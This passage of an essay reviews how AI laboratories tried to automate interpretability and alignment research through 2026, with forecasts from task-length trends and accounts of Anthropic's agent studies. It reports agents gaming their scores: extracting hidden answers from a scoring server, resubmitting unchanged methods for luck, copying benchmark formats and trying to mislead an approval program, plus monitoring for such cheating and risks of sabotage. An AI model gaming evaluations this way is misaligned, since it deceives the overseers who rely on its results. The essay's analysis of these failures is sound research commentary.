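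By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin recorded an interview with him, Nanda had also stopped expecting researchers to reverse-engineer AI models completely and hoped for partial understanding instead. Picking up 90% of the concepts that a model uses, 90% of the time, should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. If the two figures are independent, researchers would pick up about 81% of the uses of concepts. That could be very useful for finding out why a model makes a common mistake, but it would be much less reassuring about a model with a hidden aim, because what they miss might include the aim.

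DeepMind set no public deadline for any of this and didn't promise to hand the work to AI. But a labelling pipeline built for sparse autoencoders loses much of its purpose when the people who would use the labels stop training the autoencoders.

### What became of each plan

| Plan | Set | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI does most alignment research | 2022 | No date | Redefined as automating AI research in general |
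| OpenAI: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 2023 | Mid-2027 | Dropped when the team ended in 2024 |
| OpenAI: automated interpretability to validate the automated researcher | 2023 | Within the same four years | Dropped as part of that plan, with some inspection of internals now going to Goodfire |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
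| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: fully explain models by breaking them into components | Before 2023 | No date | No longer the main priority |
| Anthropic: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Google DeepMind: reverse-engineer models completely | Before 2025 | No date | Dropped in favour of partial, practical understanding |

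The only target that a laboratory has clearly met isn't about alignment or interpretability. The plans ended for different reasons, so this doesn't show that automation failed everywhere else.

OpenAI's Superalignment team ended because its leaders left, and it may have lacked computing power. It didn't last long enough to show whether its approach would have worked. At DeepMind the method was the obstacle, because simple probes matched or beat sparse autoencoders, regardless of how well a model could label the features. Anthropic shifted largely because it needed near-term results, but its older agenda had also progressed slowly, and no one has a complete account of any commercial model.

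Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular overview from September 2026, also attributes the field's setbacks to its methods. Different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and a better labeller wouldn't have made them agree.

Nick Cammarata, who helped build OpenAI's 2023 labelling pipeline and now works at Goodfire, offers a more radical version of this diagnosis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition and didn't need sparse autoencoders. His main example is InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense to researchers. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He recommends studying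 neurons directly and having agents run large numbers of experiments.

If he is right, automation was mostly applied to the wrong objects and could now make quick progress. He calls this a working hypothesis, and there are reasons to wait for more evidence. Human judges found random directions in BERT's activations as meaningful as its neurons, so neurons that seem easy to interpret need to be compared with a baseline that shouldn't be interpretable. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be hard to interpret even without superposition.

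Tan blames automation more directly. He thinks automation won't advance interpretability until people can also automate some of the evaluation, and that there are no good tools yet for evaluating the evaluators. His diagnosis fits the circuit agents better than the autoencoders, because the agents' mistakes are hard to spot without a published answer. The two diagnoses are compatible. Poor methods explain why so many labels were of little use, and researchers took a year or more to find this out because evaluation was weak.

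### Handover from 2023 to 2026

The four arrangements from the first section give a rough scale for the whole record: labelling in one pass, running experiments, auditing a whole model, and choosing the question as well.

| Year | Highest level that AI tried | What happened | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Running experiments, on small artificial functions | The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. One-shot labels covered every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but most scored poorly | Choose the inputs worth trying, and find the few good labels |
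| 2024 | Running experiments, on neurons in vision models | MAIA's labels were often about as good as experts'. One-shot labelling became cheap enough for millions of features | Stop the agent from looking only for confirming evidence |
| 2025 | Auditing a whole model | Anthropic's investigator found a hidden goal in 13% of single runs, and the company used auditing agents on a commercial model | Read the suspicious conversations and decide what to report |
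| 2026 | Carrying out whole small projects, sometimes on open questions | Agents wrote complete reports, but none of the 20 interpretability projects in one study gave error bars or a significance test for its main results | Choose the projects, and check nearly everything |

AI systems tried a more ambitious kind of work almost every year, but the results that people could accept without checking advanced much more slowly. One-shot labelling has been in everyday use since 2024, yet Meng and colleagues examined labels closely in 2026 and found that about half of those they could assess were wrong.

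The levels also did not become useful in order. Anthropic began using auditing agents in real work in 2025, while circuit agents in 2026 still did no better overall than a pipeline with fixed experiments. Auditing looks harder, since the agent has to search a whole model, but its output is often a conversation in which the model does something odd, and a person can read that in a few minutes. Confirming an agent's claim about what attention head 9.9 does takes far longer. This suggests that the handover has gone furthest where people can easily check the result, regardless of how hard the work is for the AI.

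The record also contradicts any simple forecast that automation will advance one level per year. An auditing agent that succeeds in 13% of runs and an agent that writes an unreliable paper have reached their levels only in the sense that someone has built them.

### The forecast from task length

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* bases a more careful forecast on time horizons, a measure developed at METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The essay estimates that open-ended interpretability research (the development of new approaches) needs a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. Assuming that horizons double every 100 to 250 days, it forecasts with 66% confidence that AI will automate this research between 2027 and 2030.

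The lower end of the range is one working week. The upper end is a reasonable guess at the length of a whole project, since Leike estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

If the current horizon is H₀ and it doubles every D months, the time until it reaches H is:

t = D × log₂(H / H₀)

METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Several estimates from that year put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, going from 16 to 40 hours would take 4 × log₂(2.5), or about 5 months, and reaching 1,000 hours would take 4 × log₂(62.5), or about 24 months.

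| Starting point | Doubling time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 100 days | Summer 2026 | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | About September 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 250 days | Early 2027 | Spring 2030 |

On the middle row, models passed the lower threshold around the time OpenAI announced its intern. METR's measurements can't confirm this, because METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. But if models did pass 40 hours in 2026, a 40-hour horizon wasn't enough. None of the interpretability agents tested that year came close to developing new approaches on its own, and the automated search in *Pando* found only modest improvements on existing tools. Some of those agents ran on models older than Mythos Preview, so this is evidence against only the lowest figures in the range. Dates from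 2028 to 2030 remain quite possible.

### Why software tasks may be a poor guide

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's November figures cover real tasks from the company's own researchers, which are closer to the work the essay discusses. These figures allow a rough comparison.

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve on which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by a constant amount with each doubling of task length. OpenAI's two length bands, one doubling apart, give the minimum two points needed to fit this curve for each month. If the middles of the bands are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months.

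This doubling rate is close to that of the software measurements, which supports the essay's method of extrapolating, but the research horizons are much shorter. In March 2026 the research horizon was about 50 minutes, while METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview that spring, nearly twenty times as long. Starting from 2.2 hours in October and doubling every five months, agents would reach 40 hours in mid-2028 and 1,000 hours in mid-2030. That would push the whole forecast towards the end of the essay's interval or beyond it.

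Each curve in this comparison rests on only two points, and the figures come from different companies' models. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths, and its researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. A better test would measure a time horizon directly on interpretability tasks, using purpose-built circuits with known answers, but no one seems to have published one.

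Task length also hides large differences between kinds of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run models in production, though all of these are technical jobs at one company. Interpretability research is probably at least as uneven, since it includes both routine experiments on a single attention head and the question of what the right units of explanation are.

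Another problem is that the hours in a project don't have to be consecutive. A pipeline that can only do ten-minute tasks can still label a million features, because each label is a separate job. The essay acknowledges that if a researcher's months of work consist of problems several people could have solved at the same time, only the longest unbroken piece should count towards the requirement. For interpretability, this could bring the date forward a long way. Leike's original plan also was to combine many small tasks, so that no single system had to keep track of a long project.

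If the work is split up, though, somebody has to decide how to divide the project and notice when a result in one part should change the plan for another. OpenAI's agents rarely did this high-level planning in 2026. A horizon measured on predefined tasks may be a poor guide to how well agents do it.

A 50% success rate also saves less time than it seems to. Take the circuit analysis that would last 40 hours by hand, with 2 hours of briefing and 10 of review. If an agent has just reached a 40-hour horizon, half of its analyses are wrong and the researcher redoes them:

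40 / (2 + 10 + 0.5 × 40) = 1.25

So an agent that only met the essay's lower threshold would make this researcher just a quarter faster, even if she caught every error. For a larger gain, she would need an agent that succeeds much more often on tasks of this length, and models reach high reliability on a given task well after they reach 50%.

The essay proposes to solve the problem of checking by scoring interpretability methods automatically, so the forecast depends on someone building the scoring scheme and on the score rewarding real progress. If the search found a new way to break down networks, people would still have to learn from it before they could improve their own research. The forecast leaves out this delay, which the essay suggests could be more than a year.

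Finally, a horizon measures what AI systems can do, not what companies choose to have them do, so having models able to do the research by 2028 would not guarantee an automated interpretability programme that year. The essay predicts that laboratories will fund automated interpretability partly because it would help them commercially, for example by getting the best performance out of a model. That may be true, but Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it had been publicly promised.

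## Does success here carry over to open-ended alignment research?

The larger plan assumes that if AI can do interpretability well, it should be able to do the rest of alignment research well too. So far AI does only parts of interpretability well. But even a mixed record can help predict how well AI will do other alignment research, provided the two kinds of work are alike in the ways that matter.

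How easily a problem can be handed to AI probably depends most on whether a score can separate good results from bad ones, whether feedback comes within hours, whether people have already stated the question, and whether mistakes come to light quickly. Open-ended alignment research often has none of these advantages. Nobody has a score that measures whether a plan to control a system more capable than its developers would work. The evidence might arrive only after the system's release, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask.

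In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which agents worked on alignment problems that have nearly all of these advantages. Neither problem was about interpretability.

### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are, and their feedback will contain mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two language models. The weak model stands in for people and labels training examples, some of them wrongly. The strong model trains on those labels, and researchers look for ways to make it end up better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

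performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the score is 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, sets this problem for pairs of chat replies, where the model has to pick the better one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

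In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents shared findings and code and had no fixed procedure, but each got a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Agents without a starting direction quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. Prescribing a sequence of steps made the agents perform worse.

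The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned existing methods for perhaps 112 working hours between them, while the agents had seven times as long and could invent new methods. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising against the test. A cleaner check was to apply the agents' two best methods to other subjects, retuning only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the researchers' own methods had scored around 0.2. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

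The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's ordinary training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored 0.78, well short of the best. They suspect they got too little information from the larger model because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between replies. The Decoder reported that the results had vanished in production. That is a fair description of this trial, but one attempt with one method can't show that nothing would transfer.

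The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. Some extracted the hidden test answers from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking how the score changed, which revealed the right answer because each question had only two options. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

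Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many there were. They also found that some shortcuts kept working on test data from a different source. A shortcut can therefore also raise scores on a held-out test if that test is similar enough to the original.

### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that their agent had retrained models to be measurably less prone to flattery, political bias and certain jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into a harmful answer). Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on a larger scale in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and leaking private information, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce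 each one.

Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and then spent about half an hour on one graphics processor training a small open model with it. Three to five public benchmarks measured the result. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

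The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 43%, and if it closes none of the gap on one of them, the score is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by closing the gap on only the easiest benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained model in nearly all the automated audits, in which another model makes up new situations to provoke the failure.

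Some of the gains came with losses in capability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but a method failed this check only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions declined in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

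#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. According to the same announcement, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person's idea must have closed well over half the gap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The researchers would probably have succeeded on some of these if they could have seen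 the results and tried again.

The agents had about 150 attempts each time, and the best of 150 noisy scores is too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and prefer to read the result as a division of labour rather than a direct comparison: people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the graphics processors. The agents tried roughly 150 ideas and kept the best for about the price of one untested human idea.

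Human ideas didn't help the agents much either. Thirty runs that started from one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still had guidance from published research, which existed for all ten failures and which they relied on heavily. On sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth), 98% of the proposed methods used the same technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A run without the literature review closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% for a run with it, though one run of each kind is weak evidence. The agents would have much less to refine on a problem for which nobody has published a promising method.

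#### A newer model as the student

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is a better sign for practical use than the Sonnet 4 trial in April. But the agent optimised against the same kind of audit used to measure its success, and Anthropic's ordinary training has to address many more problems than these ten. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains last through further training on other tasks.

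#### Cheating and the new title

One monitoring program read the code of every method before it ran, and another compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before seeing any results. The comparison prevents one of the most common faults in agent-written research, a description that doesn't match the code. After the runs, a monitor searched all 1,601 transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread the suspicious ones in full and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%.

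In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Some cases were of more than one kind. Only one cheating entry, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

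The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the agents and the model that confirmed the cases were both Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that later models might not.

The study's title became more modest after publication. Anthropic announced the study on 28 August in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), and the paper is now called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its main text doesn't explain the change, but other wording also became more modest. The earlier text says that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works, while the later text says only that evaluations chosen in advance do. The methods are now said to "largely" preserve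 general capability, where before they were said to preserve it, and the abstract now describes the human ideas as one-shot. The researchers probably wanted to claim success only for failures that someone already knows how to measure.

### Two questions without a score

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to ordinary research. They gave the agents two unpublished research questions, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

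Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, since both would fail one time in four even if half of such results were acceptable. Authors may also judge an agent's answer by how closely it resembles their own. The contrast with the August study is still informative, because the agents in both studies could write code, run experiments and report what happened. In August, the agents could use a numerical score to decide which of 150 attempts to keep. Here, only people could judge whether the work was good, and they found it unacceptable despite the agents' willingness to report negative results.

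### From scored problems to the rest

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experimental research from direct work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, and from conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Weak-to-strong supervision is experimental research, and work on the ten failures is mostly direct. Neither study automated conceptual research, because people supplied the measures before the agents started. The case for a wider handover therefore depends on some way for success on the scored problems to carry over to the others.

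Wen and colleagues propose the least ambitious route, in which agents take over well-specified problems and leave people more time for vague ones. The agents don't need to be good at vague problems, but the work left to people limits the speedup. If agents took over 30% of alignment researchers' work and people spent no time reviewing it, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

Carlsmith hopes to use research that people can check by experiment to help them evaluate research that they can't check this way. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI systems, see inside them and detect scheming, and people would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could plausibly fail.

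Anthropic's idea is that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, the company could use it to train AI to judge work with no clear right answer, such as planning a research project. It would be hard to know whether the method still worked on such work. In April, the best method scored half as high on coding as on mathematics, the runner-up made results worse on coding, and the method researchers tried on Sonnet 4 had no measurable effect. The researchers could see this because they had correct labels to compare with, which might not exist for research plans.

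Anthropic also suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for agents' lack of research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas will work. This depends on how accurately someone can tell good results from bad ones. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good and agents produce 150 ideas. A test that passes every good idea and 1% of bad ones will accept about 1.5 of each, so half of the accepted ideas are good. If a reviewer instead passes every good idea and 20% of bad ones, about 30 bad ideas are accepted along with the 1.5 good ones, so only 5% of the accepted ideas are good. Producing ten times as many ideas doesn't improve either percentage, and it gives the reviewer ten times as many ideas to check.

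Bowkis and colleagues argue that these wrong acceptances are the main danger. They distinguish three ways automated alignment research could fail. An AI system could deliberately sabotage the work. People and AI together could find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, so that developers release a misaligned system believing it is safe. This third failure doesn't require any bad intent by the AI, so evidence that an agent is honest wouldn't rule it out.

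Wentworth worries about clients who can't recognise bad work, which also gives reason to expect plausible but wrong results. Chen and colleagues accept this argument for tasks that are hard to supervise, but say their own problem is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks determine the outcome. The disagreement is therefore more about whether good measures will ever exist for the problems that matter most than about what agents can do today.

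Some supporters answer that people don't have to solve those problems themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes to reach a "much easier" goal, a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Building that trust seems harder than matching people's ability, because it requires a way to tell whether the research is good. Companies may hand the research to AI without one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says they fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

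### Where interpretability falls

Interpretability includes some problems that look like Anthropic's scored ones and others that look like the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

| Work | Does a score exist? | Is feedback fast? | Do people state the question? | Do errors show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Yes, based on correct labels | Yes | Yes | Usually, on new subjects |
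| Reducing ten known failures | Yes, from several benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Usually, on hidden tests |
| Finding a planted behaviour | Yes, because researchers planted it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling a feature | Yes, but wrong labels can score well | Yes | Yes | Only if someone tests the label further |
| Explaining a circuit | Partly, by comparison with earlier papers or by intervention | Yes | Yes | Often only to someone who knows the circuit |
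| Auditing a real model | No | For suspicious findings | Only in general terms | False alarms often do, missed behaviours don't |
| Answering an open research question | No | No | Yes, in Kirgis and colleagues' study | If experts look closely |
| Deciding what evidence would show that an advanced system is safe | No | No | Not fully | Perhaps only after release |

Labelling has had a score since 2023, along with fast feedback and plenty of test cases, but these haven't made it the great success of automated interpretability. Even networks with random weights got good label scores, so the score wasn't measuring quite what researchers wanted. In weak-to-strong supervision, the score compares answers with correct labels, so there is less room for this kind of mistake.

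The August benchmarks fall somewhere between the two. A benchmark for deception covers certain kinds of lie under certain kinds of pressure, and the researchers call their evaluations proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use. The team took more precautions than the early labelling projects, including hidden tests and a check on other abilities. Still, the history of labelling suggests some of these gains will shrink once other researchers think of controls the original team didn't include.

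A reliable score doesn't guarantee progress either. The automated search in *Pando* also had a reliable score to improve, and it gained little. The agents in the August study tried about twice as many methods per failure as that search tried in total, and they did far better. The difference may be because training methods for known failures were already good and needed refinement, while interpretability has fewer good methods to start from.

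These agents did find interpretability useful as part of larger methods. One of the April methods, which scored 0.93, starts with a probe that searches the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true from false. In August, agents working on sycophancy used steering to make a model write cleaner training examples. In both cases the agents could tell from the score whether the technique had worked, and nobody had to decide whether it revealed what the model was representing. AI will probably use interpretability in research that can be scored well before people can accept its explanations without checking them.

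The same reasoning makes success in interpretability weaker evidence than failure. The parts that went best, such as finding planted behaviours, went well largely because somebody already knew the answer, so they are weak evidence about work where nobody does. The weak results are more worrying. Circuit agents could test their ideas on the network itself and still did no better overall than a fixed pipeline. It would be surprising if similar agents did better on questions that allow no experiments. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because poor units of explanation caused some of interpretability's trouble, and other alignment research may not have that problem.

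Researchers could test the inference more directly with material from the August study. The agents wrote a short paper about each method before they saw its score, so there are about 1,600 papers on methods with known scores. Experienced researchers could read a sample of the papers without the scores and pick the methods they would accept. If they chose well, people might be able to supervise agents on problems that have no score. If they chose little better than chance, the agents' success in August depended almost entirely on the benchmarks.
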